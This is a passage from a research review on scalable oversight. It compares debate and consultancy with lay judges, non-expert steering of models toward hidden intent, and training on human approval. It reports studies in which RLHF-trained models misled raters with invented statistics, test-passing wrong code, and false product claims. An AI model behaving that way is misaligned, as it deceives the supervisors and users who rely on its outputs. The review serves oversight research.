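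In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results with stronger models as advocates. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. The figures for model judges were 76, 54 and 48 per cent. When the researchers selected the most persuasive of several drafts for each speech, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar benefit from training debaters to win.

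Quotation accounted for much of the success. In Khan and colleagues' tests with a model judge, accuracy was highest when advocates could only quote and fell when they could only argue. Parrish and colleagues' workers had also benefited from the passages but not from the arguments. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right.

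Kenton and colleagues then tried nine tasks with models as judges, including some in mathematics and logic where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Where the text was hidden, debate also beat the judge answering alone, though judges did better still when they could read the text. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when half the consultants are told to mislead. In a variant where consultants chose their own answer, judges believed them as readily when they were wrong as when they were right. Judges caught more of the mistakes when one side of a debate chose its answer and the other opposed it.

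These results suggest that debate helped mainly by revealing hidden passages to the judge. They are weaker evidence that debate helps someone who has all the documents but lacks the knowledge to interpret them.

### Judges who start with a belief

The most informative study for lay supervision is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). It collected 507 human judgements on ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. The advocates, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text to quote from and argued from what they had learned in training. The judges had only their general knowledge.

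To find out what each judge believed beforehand, Carro and colleagues wrote two pairs of statements for every question, one general and one specific. In one example, the general statements were that people have, or have not, built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The specific statements were that in the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it funded research into them and gave up. Somebody who wrongly believes that no such aircraft have been built is more likely to choose the false statement that the United States gave up, because a country has no reason to ban something that does not exist.

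Participants chose a general statement, then a specific one, and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read three rounds of debate or questioned a consultant for three rounds, and chose between the specific statements again. Each person judged only one case. The researchers roughly balanced the number of people who started with the true general belief and the number who started with the false one.

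Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among the 92 people who judged a debate in this way. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Debate also raised confidence, but by less, from 58 to 68.

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. With 92 judges, the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, too wide to rule out guessing. The changes of mind are better evidence. In the debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. If the same 23 people had switched at random, only 13 or 14 would have ended up right. In the consultancies, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to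 the wrong one, so the changes did not improve accuracy overall.

Most of the improvement came from people who had started with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, so most of them still gave the wrong answer after the debate. Accuracy among the others rose from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent. Neither change was significant on its own. Combining judges helped further. When the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. People who discussed the debate with one another, however, became more confident but no more accurate.

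The study has no experts of the kind that sandwiching requires. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from published sources, and no specialist checked them. The questions are also simple in structure, because a judge needs an unfamiliar fact rather than a long chain of reasoning.

Carro and colleagues' way of measuring beliefs would suit a study of intent. Before a supervisor sees any model output, researchers could ask her to write down what she thinks the instruction requests. They would then know whether an item is divergent for her, and could count both the misreadings that supervision corrected and the correct readings that it replaced with wrong ones. She should answer in her own words, because a choice between two readings would alert her to the one she had missed. Writing an answer down may make people cling to it. Carro and colleagues' results cannot settle this,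 because everyone in their study stated their beliefs first.

### Models in place of human judges

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges and collected more than 75,000 decisions. The models already had most of the facts, so the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into each model's standing instructions to make it resemble an uninformed person. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure for people and for Claude Sonnet 4, the model the researchers tested most fully.

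| Judge | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People who held the true general belief | 60.4 → 58.3 | 61.7 → 70.2 |
| People who held the false general belief | 37.5 → 34.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the true belief | 92.0 → 75.0 | 91.4 → 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the false belief | 11.0 → 21.0 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given no belief | 84.4 → 76.6 | 85.3 → 78.9 |

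Among judges who started with a false belief, debate helped people and consultancy did not, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 improved under consultancy and got slightly worse under debate. A researcher who used this model to pilot methods for correcting mistaken supervisors would have chosen consultancy, which left people more confident but no more accurate.

The effect of debate was different for other models. When they were given no belief, debate significantly improved accuracy only for GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, and it cut the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by ten points averaged over true and false beliefs, but it reached only 20.2 per cent when it started from the false belief. Researchers who run a pilot with model judges may therefore learn more about the model they chose than about the method.

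The instructions may be part of the problem. The models had to answer from an assigned point of view but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these demands may have conflicted for the models. The deeper problem is that the models still had the facts, so their task was to choose how long to stay in character rather than to assess the arguments for a fact, as a person who had never heard of it would have to.

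This did not arise when the judges lacked a document. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate, consultancy and unaided guessing came out in the same order for human judges as for model judges. A story can be withheld from a model as well as from a person, provided the model was not trained on it. Michael and colleagues caution that models may have been trained on the stories, because they are in the public domain.

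Models can stand in for lay judges more safely when researchers can keep the relevant information from them by withholding a text. Researchers cannot withhold the medical sense of "negative" this way, and newer models probably know more such conventions than the ones tested here. Model judges are therefore a poor basis for choosing between supervision methods in an intent experiment.

### Judging an answer in plain view

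*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, seems at first to contradict this pessimism about model judges. In its experiments, a weaker model labelled a stronger model's answers to programming problems and abstract puzzles as right or wrong. The judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. A critic, another copy of the stronger model, said whether it agreed with the answer and why.

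No model had to defend a position it thought was false. The critic was free to agree, and in the consultancies used for comparison the model defended its own answer, which makes consultancy a fairer baseline than in the earlier studies. With three of the five model pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. With the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

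Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one of the pairings where debate did not help, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. When the critic was present, the judge summarised its claims instead of testing them. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

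The judges in the two 2026 studies had different tasks. Carro and colleagues' judges had to give up a belief and could not test what the advocates told them, whereas a judge of a computer program can work through an example and see whether the program fails. The May study measured only the accuracy of the labels, without training a model on them, and it leaves open whether the benefit extends to work that no program can check, such as deciding what an instruction means.

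### Debating what an instruction meant

Debate needs two stated answers and evidence that the judge can weigh. Researchers running an intent experiment can write out two readings of the instruction as the answers, but the evidence may be harder to find. Suppose one advocate defends the lay reading of "negative findings" and the other defends the medical one. Both can quote the patient's notes accurately, because the notes contain both kinds of finding. One can cite a general dictionary and the other a medical one. The judge still has to decide which usage the doctor was following.

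Zhang and colleagues prove limits on how often a person who checks small parts of a claim will accept a false one. The claim must be definitely true or false, and each check must have a known chance of exposing it if it is false. In their example, an organiser checks one randomly chosen requirement of a conference timetable, and a timetable with a clash has a known minimum chance of failing. The expert's record settles whether a claim about intent is true or false, but the supervisor has no check with a known chance of exposing a false one. Every line in a list of worrying results matches the patient's notes, so she could verify each line and still accept the wrong list.

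Some of Michael and colleagues' debates were in effect about intent. Judges had to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and debaters later rated about one question in ten as completely arguable. On such questions, participants had to work out what the writer had in mind and what mistakes the writer might have made. Without a decisive quotation, they relied on what they all knew about the writer and how the questions had come about.

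Debate over competing readings could work in the same way if the supervisor has some evidence of how the author writes and what the work is for. If the doctor's earlier notes put "no fever, no neck stiffness" under the heading "negatives", an advocate can quote them and a lay person can follow the point. A department's glossary or the form on which the list will appear would also help. If the purpose is only in the doctor's head and the experts' record, the supervisor can judge only which advocate sounds better.

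A supervisor who is shown an obvious reading beside a strange one may guess that the strange one is there because it is right. A critic like the one in the May study would avoid some of this, since nobody has to write out the readings in advance. The model carries out the instruction, and a second copy with no access to the intended answer comments on whether the author might have meant something else. If it raises the medical sense of "negative", the supervisor can look it up. But two copies of one model may share a misreading, in which case the critic will approve the wrong list. Even if the critic raises the right reading, the supervisor may not accept it. Of the 45 people in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition who started with the false general belief, 25 still chose the wrong statement after an advocate had argued for the right one.

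## Experiments in which non-experts steer a model toward a target they cannot check

Unlike a debate judge, a supervisor working on intent usually has no written answers to choose between. She has to steer the model by answering its questions, asking her own and deciding when the result is good enough, without being able to compare it with what the instruction meant. The closest published experiment is the February 2026 website study by Zhou and colleagues, although in that study the purpose is the user's own and nobody has to interpret a specialist's words.

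### From a one-line request to a requirements document

Zhou and colleagues collected interface components from real websites, along with public information about each site, and had a language model turn these into the kind of requirements document that a product manager gives to developers. Each document served as the hidden intent and covered the product's purpose, its core functions, general qualities such as speed and reliability, business rules, and user experience design. It left out low-level technical detail, on which a non-expert would have no view. A model also wrote the short request a lay person might start with, such as one for a Spanish-language news site for readers in Peru.

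The questioning model turns the request into a tree. The five main branches match the five parts of the document, and the leaves are topics small enough to settle in a few questions. The model takes the leaves one at a time and offers options for the user to choose or rank. After each leaf, it summarises the user's preferences, adds them to a running record and revises the rest of the tree to fit. In the news example, the model dropped a planned topic on market analysis after the user put professionals ahead of other readers and chose data journalism as the site's main strength. When no leaves remain, a model writes the full document from the record.

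To score the result, a model breaks the hidden document into atomic requirements, such as "multi-factor authentication for security", and a model judge marks which of them the new document satisfies. Zhou and colleagues compared three models as judges, and each pair agreed 87 to 90 per cent of the time. Human annotators called only 0.5 per cent of the requirements unreasonable, but no web professional confirmed that the documents met them.

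### How much the questions added

The table shows the average share of requirements met over 37 test cases. The coding tools (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) wrote a document from the opening request without talking to the user. In free conversation, the same simulated user chatted with the model without a tree to organise the questions.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Free conversation | Question tree |
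|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues' headline figure, a 54 per cent improvement, is the tree's gain over free conversation with Gemini. Free conversation is a weak baseline, because with Gemini and Claude it produced worse documents than asking the user nothing. Compared with the coding tools, the tree improved the score by 39 per cent for GPT-5, 19 per cent for Gemini and less than 4 per cent for Claude. The gain over free conversation also depends on how the scores are averaged. The overall score is meant to be the share of all requirements met, but a plain average of Gemini's scores on the five parts of the document gives 0.403 for free conversation and 0.528 for the tree, a gain of 31 per cent. The same calculation reduces GPT-5's gain from 33 to 18 per cent.

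The coding tools met about half the requirements knowing only the opening request. Any competent developer would presumably include those requirements, so meeting them is little evidence of steering. A stricter measure is the share of the remaining requirements that the questions recovered. With the tree, GPT-5 closed 36 per cent of the gap between Codex's score and a perfect one. Gemini closed 17 per cent of its gap, and Claude closed 5 per cent, which is too small a gain to mean much with 37 cases.

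Some of the improvement carried over to finished websites. When Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from the documents and judged them itself, the share of requirements met rose from 0.338 without interaction to 0.656 with the tree. Human judges, who scored only the sites that could be put online, also rated the tree's sites higher. In a further test on the first two parts of the document, Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of the question format from that of the tree. Multiple-choice questions alone raised the score on core functions by 4.7 per cent, while carrying preferences forward through the tree raised it by 11.7 per cent, even with a small model doing the updating. Keeping a record of preferences therefore seems to matter more than making questions easy to answer.

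That record could cause problems on a divergent item. Zhou and colleagues warn that accumulated preferences may amplify an early misunderstanding and lead the system to settle on the wrong objective. A supervisor who takes "negative findings" to mean bad news might answer the first question on that basis, and the model would then prune the branch where the medical meaning could have come up.

### Who answered the questions

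In the main experiment, the language model DeepSeek-R1 played the user, with the hidden document in its instructions. This setup suits a study in which the user is supposed to know the intent, but it would leak the intent to the user if only an expert were supposed to know it. Zhou and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 because Claude and GPT-5 would not answer "don't care" or "don't know" as a convincing non-expert would.

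They also checked the simulation against people. Human annotators received a requirements document and an unfinished conversation, and chose the user's next answer. They agreed with one another 72.2 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 67.7 per cent of the time, so the simulator was not far behind a person doing the same task. But the task was to look up answers in a finished document, whereas people who want a website have only a partial idea of it and may change their minds when they see the options. Researchers who fix the intended answers for an experiment also have reason for caution, because people who had the whole purpose in writing still disagreed on more than a quarter of the questions about it.

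The one hired participant also worked from requirements that the researchers supplied. Over ten cases with GPT-5, the score rose as the participant answered more questions. There was no comparison condition, so it is unclear whether the tree helped this person more than an ordinary conversation would have. In one of the published exchanges, about a tool that monitors how fast websites load, the participant answered two of three questions by accepting the model's recommendation. Such answers give the model no information about what the user wants. The finished document included the real-time dashboard that the hidden document required, but not the command-line tool or the interface for other programs.

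### Training the questioner

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a lay user's reactions could train a model to ask better questions. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A simulated user again answered the questions. In one run, the only reward was a penalty for each "don't care" answer, on the theory that it marked a wasted question.

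In another run they added an "expert reward". After each leaf, a model judge compared the record so far with the hidden document and rewarded progress towards it. The reward also included the final document's score. The table gives the average score on all five parts of the document.

| Training | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the document | GPT-5 writes the document |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.532 | 0.616 |
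| User feedback only | 0.536 | 0.629 |
| User feedback and expert reward | 0.559 | 0.659 |

Zhou and colleagues report the first figure as 0.527 in their main results, but the five scores behind it average 0.532, which matches their appendix. If 0.532 is correct, user feedback alone gained less than half a point with Gemini. Training covered only the product's purpose and core functions, and both improved. The scores for general qualities and business rules, which training left out, fell from 0.539 to 0.522 and from 0.524 to 0.496. When GPT-5 wrote the document, no part got worse.

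Zhou and colleagues see this as evidence that non-experts' feedback can be enough to improve a stronger model. The result points in that direction, but the effect is small and the non-expert was a model. The reward also has a flaw that would matter more with a specialist's instruction. A questioner trained to avoid "don't care" answers will learn to avoid topics whose importance the user does not see. If a lay supervisor were asked whether a list of negative findings should include signs that the doctor looked for and did not find, she might well say she doesn't care, and training would then discourage the one question that could have corrected her.

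Most of the improvement came with the expert reward, which breaks the rule that no expert knowledge may enter training. The model never sees the hidden documents of the test cases, but it learns from the reward which questions tend to uncover what such documents contain. A developer could not use such a reward in a field where no expert is available to say what the right document would be, so the relevant gain for sandwiching is the one from user feedback alone.

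### What gets lost between person and model

Unlike the website study, the medical study by Bean and colleagues had a large number of real lay people and answers set by specialists. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+.

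On their own, the models chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People using them did so at most 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group, which was not given a model. The gap was wider for naming a relevant condition. Given the full scenario, the models named one about 95 per cent of the time. In the transcripts, they did so in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5 per cent of participants' final answers included one, so the larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition.

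Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were right. The conditions participants then listed were right 38.7 per cent of the time, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Some participants cited the model's manner when explaining their choices, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others handled the model well. One held back a piece of information and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested.

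Less information was lost on the way into the model, and better questions from the model might recover some of it. Of the 16 participants in the close reading whose first message was incomplete, seven added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors have long relied on history-taking to get this information from patients. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. Models still seem to be worse than doctors at taking a history. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and models questioned the same simulated patient on 60 difficult cases. The physicians reached the right diagnosis 48 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the models, and needed 40 per cent fewer turns.

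Better questions would not help when a person fails to recognise a correct answer from the model. Medical students may recognise more correct answers than lay people. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. The cases and models differed from those in Bean and colleagues' study, so training may not fully explain the difference between the two studies' results. But if it explains much of the difference, an experiment that recruits people with a little background in the field could make a supervision method look far better than it would be for lay people.

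Bean and colleagues also ran their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and they did well on different scenarios. This especially weakens the website results, because Zhou and colleagues used only a simulated user to compare free conversation with the tree. A tree of small questions might help real people more than it helped the simulator, because people forget to mention things, or less, because they answer carelessly and accept recommendations.

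### When training on approval stops tracking correctness

Most chat assistants are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the assistant is trained to score well with the reward model. If people cannot tell a right output from a wrong one that looks right, the assistant can improve its score by becoming more convincing.

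Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, now several generations old. One answered questions about the QuALITY stories and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs for contest problems. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot had checked programs with only a couple of simple tests of their own.

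New participants then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes per program. These time limits did not apply to the feedback used in training.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, points | Wrong outputs approved, before → after, % |
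|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The story model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, whereas the earlier version had sometimes contradicted itself. Wrong programs now passed every test the students wrote and were harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on them and still made more mistakes.

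The story results have since come into doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The model in training received only the opening of each one, which in about 87 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have detected it if it had. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not rerun the other two settings or the human judging. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters cannot read everything either, but the original paper did not mention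 it and presented the training as standard practice.

The criticism is persuasive for ordinary chat training, but a study of intent is different. A lay rater who does not know the medical sense of "negative" can reward only what looks right to her, like a reward model that has never seen the story. But the model she rates probably knows the medical sense, whereas the model in the story experiment had not read the story. Chandna and colleagues gave the story to the model and the reward model at the same time, so their experiment cannot show what happens when the model has the information and the rater lacks it.

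A shopping experiment comes closer to that case. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see every product feature, while the customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn the features only by asking. One version trained on satisfaction ratings given straight after the conversation. The other trained on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A language model supplied the ratings in training, and 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

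People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, rating the one trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. After learning whether their purchase met the requirement, they lowered the first chatbot's rating to 2.65 and left the second's almost unchanged at 3.71. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision, giving −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close it was to the cheapest suitable price. Customers averaged −0.16 with the first chatbot, worse than buying nothing, and 0.43 with the second. The first chatbot had learned to say that products met requirements when they did not. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports the same pattern in a similar marketplace, where training on feedback pushed the share of top ratings above 80 per cent and increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and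 technically true but misleading statements.

The customers could eventually find out that they had bought the wrong television, because the requirement was theirs. A lay supervisor working from a specialist's instruction can't discover a mistake this way unless somebody tells her how the specialist reacted, which would leak the specialist's answer. The model could simulate the reaction, for example by describing what a doctor would do next with the list. That might expose the misreading, but only if the simulated doctor used the medical sense of the word.

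Lay ratings are also a limited guide when researchers use them only to compare models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated three models' answers to 30 medical questions from a public forum, without knowing which model had written which. The physicians' criteria included medical accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were. An answer can score well on all three lay scales and still be wrong, so these scores alone cannot show which model gives the best medical advice. A Google study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), found that people rated a health chatbot as more helpful and relevant when it asked about their circumstances before answering. That is encouraging for Zhou and colleagues' approach, but the outcome was again a rating, and people may like being asked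 questions whether or not the answers improve.

### The parts nobody has tried

None of these experiments gave lay people an expert's instruction whose wording would mislead them and then scored the result against what the expert meant. Bean and colleagues had doctors set the correct answers, but the questions were about medical facts, and participants knew they might get them wrong. Zhou and colleagues scored results against an intent, but a language model had written that intent and the user already knew it. So nobody knows how often a lay supervisor notices that an ordinary-looking instruction has a second meaning, or whether a model's questions can prompt her to notice without giving away the answer.

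Both studies also lack a measure of how well experts would do in the same setup. Zhou and colleagues treat a perfect match with the hidden document as the upper limit, but they never had a web professional answer the same questions, so GPT-5's score of 0.670 could be close to the best this kind of questioning can achieve or far below it. Bean and colleagues measured what the models could do with the full scenario, which is a useful reference, but they did not measure what doctors could have done with the same chat window.

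Oversight procedures with human judges are also overdue for a fair test against ordinary conversation. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they knew of no public test in which such a procedure had beaten letting people talk to a modern frontier model that was free to give its own view. Zhou and colleagues made that kind of comparison, but with a simulated user. The same method would work with real participants, but it would need many more people than the one person they hired.

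Training is the hardest part to add. It would mean rewarding a model only on lay supervisors' reactions to divergent items, withholding the experts' answers until the end, and then checking whether correctness had risen with approval. The shopping results suggest that it might not. An experiment with a fixed model avoids this risk and can still show whether lay people recover the intended meaning, so it makes sense to run it first. Success would not establish that the same supervisors' approval is safe to train on.

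## Choosing a domain and instructions on which experts are still ahead

To run the missing experiment, researchers need instructions that specialists understand and lay people misread, and a model that can follow them as intended but often doesn't. The requirement for the model is the hardest to meet. When Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, experts were clearly ahead of models in law, medicine and science. Models now match or beat experts on many knowledge tests.

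### Four criteria for a project

A follow-up to Cotra's proposal, also from 2021, gave four criteria for choosing a sandwiching project. The project needs an aligned metric, a trustworthy way of telling whether the model did what people wanted. The model must be able to outperform its supervisors. There must be headroom, meaning simple methods fall well short of the best possible score. The researchers also need a plan of attack, a method they have reason to think will beat the simple ones.

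Intent is well suited to measurement because answers can be scored against the expert's record of what she meant. Other experts should still be able to recover the same meaning from the same documents.

Here, the model's capability includes both knowledge of the specialist's convention and the ability to do the work. Researchers can test for the knowledge by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what the phrase means in that field. If the model lacks that knowledge, a supervisor can't elicit it.

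Instruction intent is most likely to fail the headroom criterion, which requires that models still fall short of experts. The shortfall should arise because the model is pursuing the wrong thing rather than because it lacks ability. A stronger version of the criterion also requires that more capable models do no better, so that the next release will not remove the problem. Intent probably meets only the weaker version, since newer models seem to be getting better at working out what people mean. Researchers should also try the simplest fix first, which is to add a sentence telling the model to read the instruction as a specialist in the field would. If that corrects most of the misreadings, a supervisor has little left to do.

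A natural approach is for the supervisor to ask the model for alternative readings of every instruction, even those that seem clear to her, and compare the consequences of each reading.

### Telling a misreading from a lack of skill

When a model drafts a contract clause that misses what the lawyer wanted, the model may have misunderstood her or may be bad at drafting. Researchers can tell which by giving the model each task twice, once in the expert's words and once with the meaning spelled out. Suppose it succeeds on 50 of 100 tasks in the expert's words and on 90 with the meaning spelled out. Misreading then explains about 40 of the failures, and lack of skill explains the other 10. Researchers should drop those 10, because a supervisor who found the right meaning would still get a bad result.

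Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind in *When Contextual Inference Fails*. They gave three models instructions for building with coloured blocks, some of which left out a colour or a number. Every model built the right structure more than 95 per cent of the time when the instructions were complete, so the models' mistakes on incomplete instructions came mostly from guessing wrongly what the speaker meant.

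The check can also show that there is little to gain. *AURA* (2026) describes a system that looks for the need behind a literal question. On 25 queries, it covered 80.3 per cent of the hidden need when it had to infer the user's intent and 86.1 per cent when the researchers supplied the intent. Misreading intent therefore accounts for only about six of the roughly 20 points by which the system fell short of full coverage, and with so few queries, even that difference could be due to chance.

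The spelled-out version of an instruction must state what the expert wants without doing any of the work. "List the signs the doctor looked for and did not find" is fair, but naming the signs would let the model copy them instead of finding them itself. Experts should judge the results because fluent writing can hide poor work. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) points out that model-written contract clauses can look polished and complete, but that good drafting requires more than fluency.

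### How far ahead the experts still are

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult tasks. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

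For four of the sets, the researchers also had scores from experts working with the internet but without models. The assisted novices beat the experts on three, including one by 41.3 to 31.0 per cent and another by 27.7 to 22.2. The experts stayed ahead on the fourth, by 32.5 to 25.3, but models working alone scored 49.2. That puts the model above both groups, while sandwiching requires it to be between them.

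Models working alone often beat the assisted novices elsewhere too, so the novices weren't getting the models' full ability out of them. Sandwiching experiments study this gap, but experts who score below the model on a question set are poorly placed to grade its answers. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is limited because only ten novices worked on the question-and-answer sets and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. No expert used a model either, so it doesn't show how well experts could have supervised one.

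Experts seem further ahead in ordinary professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that involved judgement or picking up patterns from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple one.

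The following month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that topped Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to where experts are still ahead.

This lead is shrinking as well. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and finds the remaining gaps harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

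Epoch's scores do not show how much of the shortfall came from misreading the instructions. The cluttered chart would make a good intent item if Fable 5.1 could produce a clean one when told to show a single message and cut everything else. If it still produced clutter, the problem would be a lack of design skill, and even a supervisor who fully understood the house style might not be able to help.

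### Whether models will infer the purpose too

Intent might be an exception to this trend, because a model can learn all of contract law without learning what a particular client wants. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, models of GPT-5's generation did well on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, when the brief laid out all the context, but appeared to do less well in occupations that require working out what a client wants but hasn't said.

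*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in open models on planning problems where the user leaves some goals unstated. Across four kinds of problem, Gemma-4-26B identified 33 to 49 per cent of the unstated goals and got at most 32 per cent of the problems completely right.

But a private purpose keeps experts ahead only until models learn to use the same clues that experts use. On a fair item, a knowledgeable reader can work out the meaning from the wording and documents, so a good enough model can too.

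An expert will still have the authority to say what she meant even after models draft better than she does. But she may eventually struggle to tell whether a long and ingenious draft does what she intended, so the items should have results a specialist can check quickly.

There is evidence that models infer more than they act on. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied messages in which someone shares something they made and wants either recognition or criticism. In six small open models, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could identify which the person wanted. It was 87 to 95 per cent accurate even when the person never said so and the model had to infer it from context, such as the object being a birthday present.

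When people made it fairly plain that they wanted recognition, three of the models still offered unrequested feedback in 35 to 43 per cent of replies. This failure is promising for sandwiching because the model has the information and a supervisor might get the model to use it. But the other three models made the mistake only 7 to 18 per cent of the time, and the larger models tended to do better. On its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model with significant progress in understanding users' intent. This fits the trend, though OpenAI is describing its own product.

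### Everyday ambiguity and specialist conventions

Models already handle much everyday ambiguity well. In Bila and colleagues' experiment, a speaker sometimes left out a colour or number that followed from the context. GPT-5.1 filled the gap as intended 98 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8 per cent. A supervisor who caught every remaining mistake would raise these scores by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

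The models did worse with a second speaker, whose omissions often broke the usual pattern. All three stated lower confidence with this speaker, though Claude's dropped only slightly. When they could ask questions for a small penalty, Gemini and Claude questioned the reliable speaker almost as often as the unreliable one. GPT-5.1 asked hardly any questions and built only 73.1 per cent of the structures correctly.

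The usual guess is also wrong when an expert uses an ordinary word in a technical sense. The model's training data probably contains the word far more often in its ordinary sense, so the model may choose that sense unless something in the documents points to the technical one. This is a reason to expect more headroom in specialist conventions, but it is still a conjecture, and the best current models may need only one mention of an oil platform to choose the right sense.

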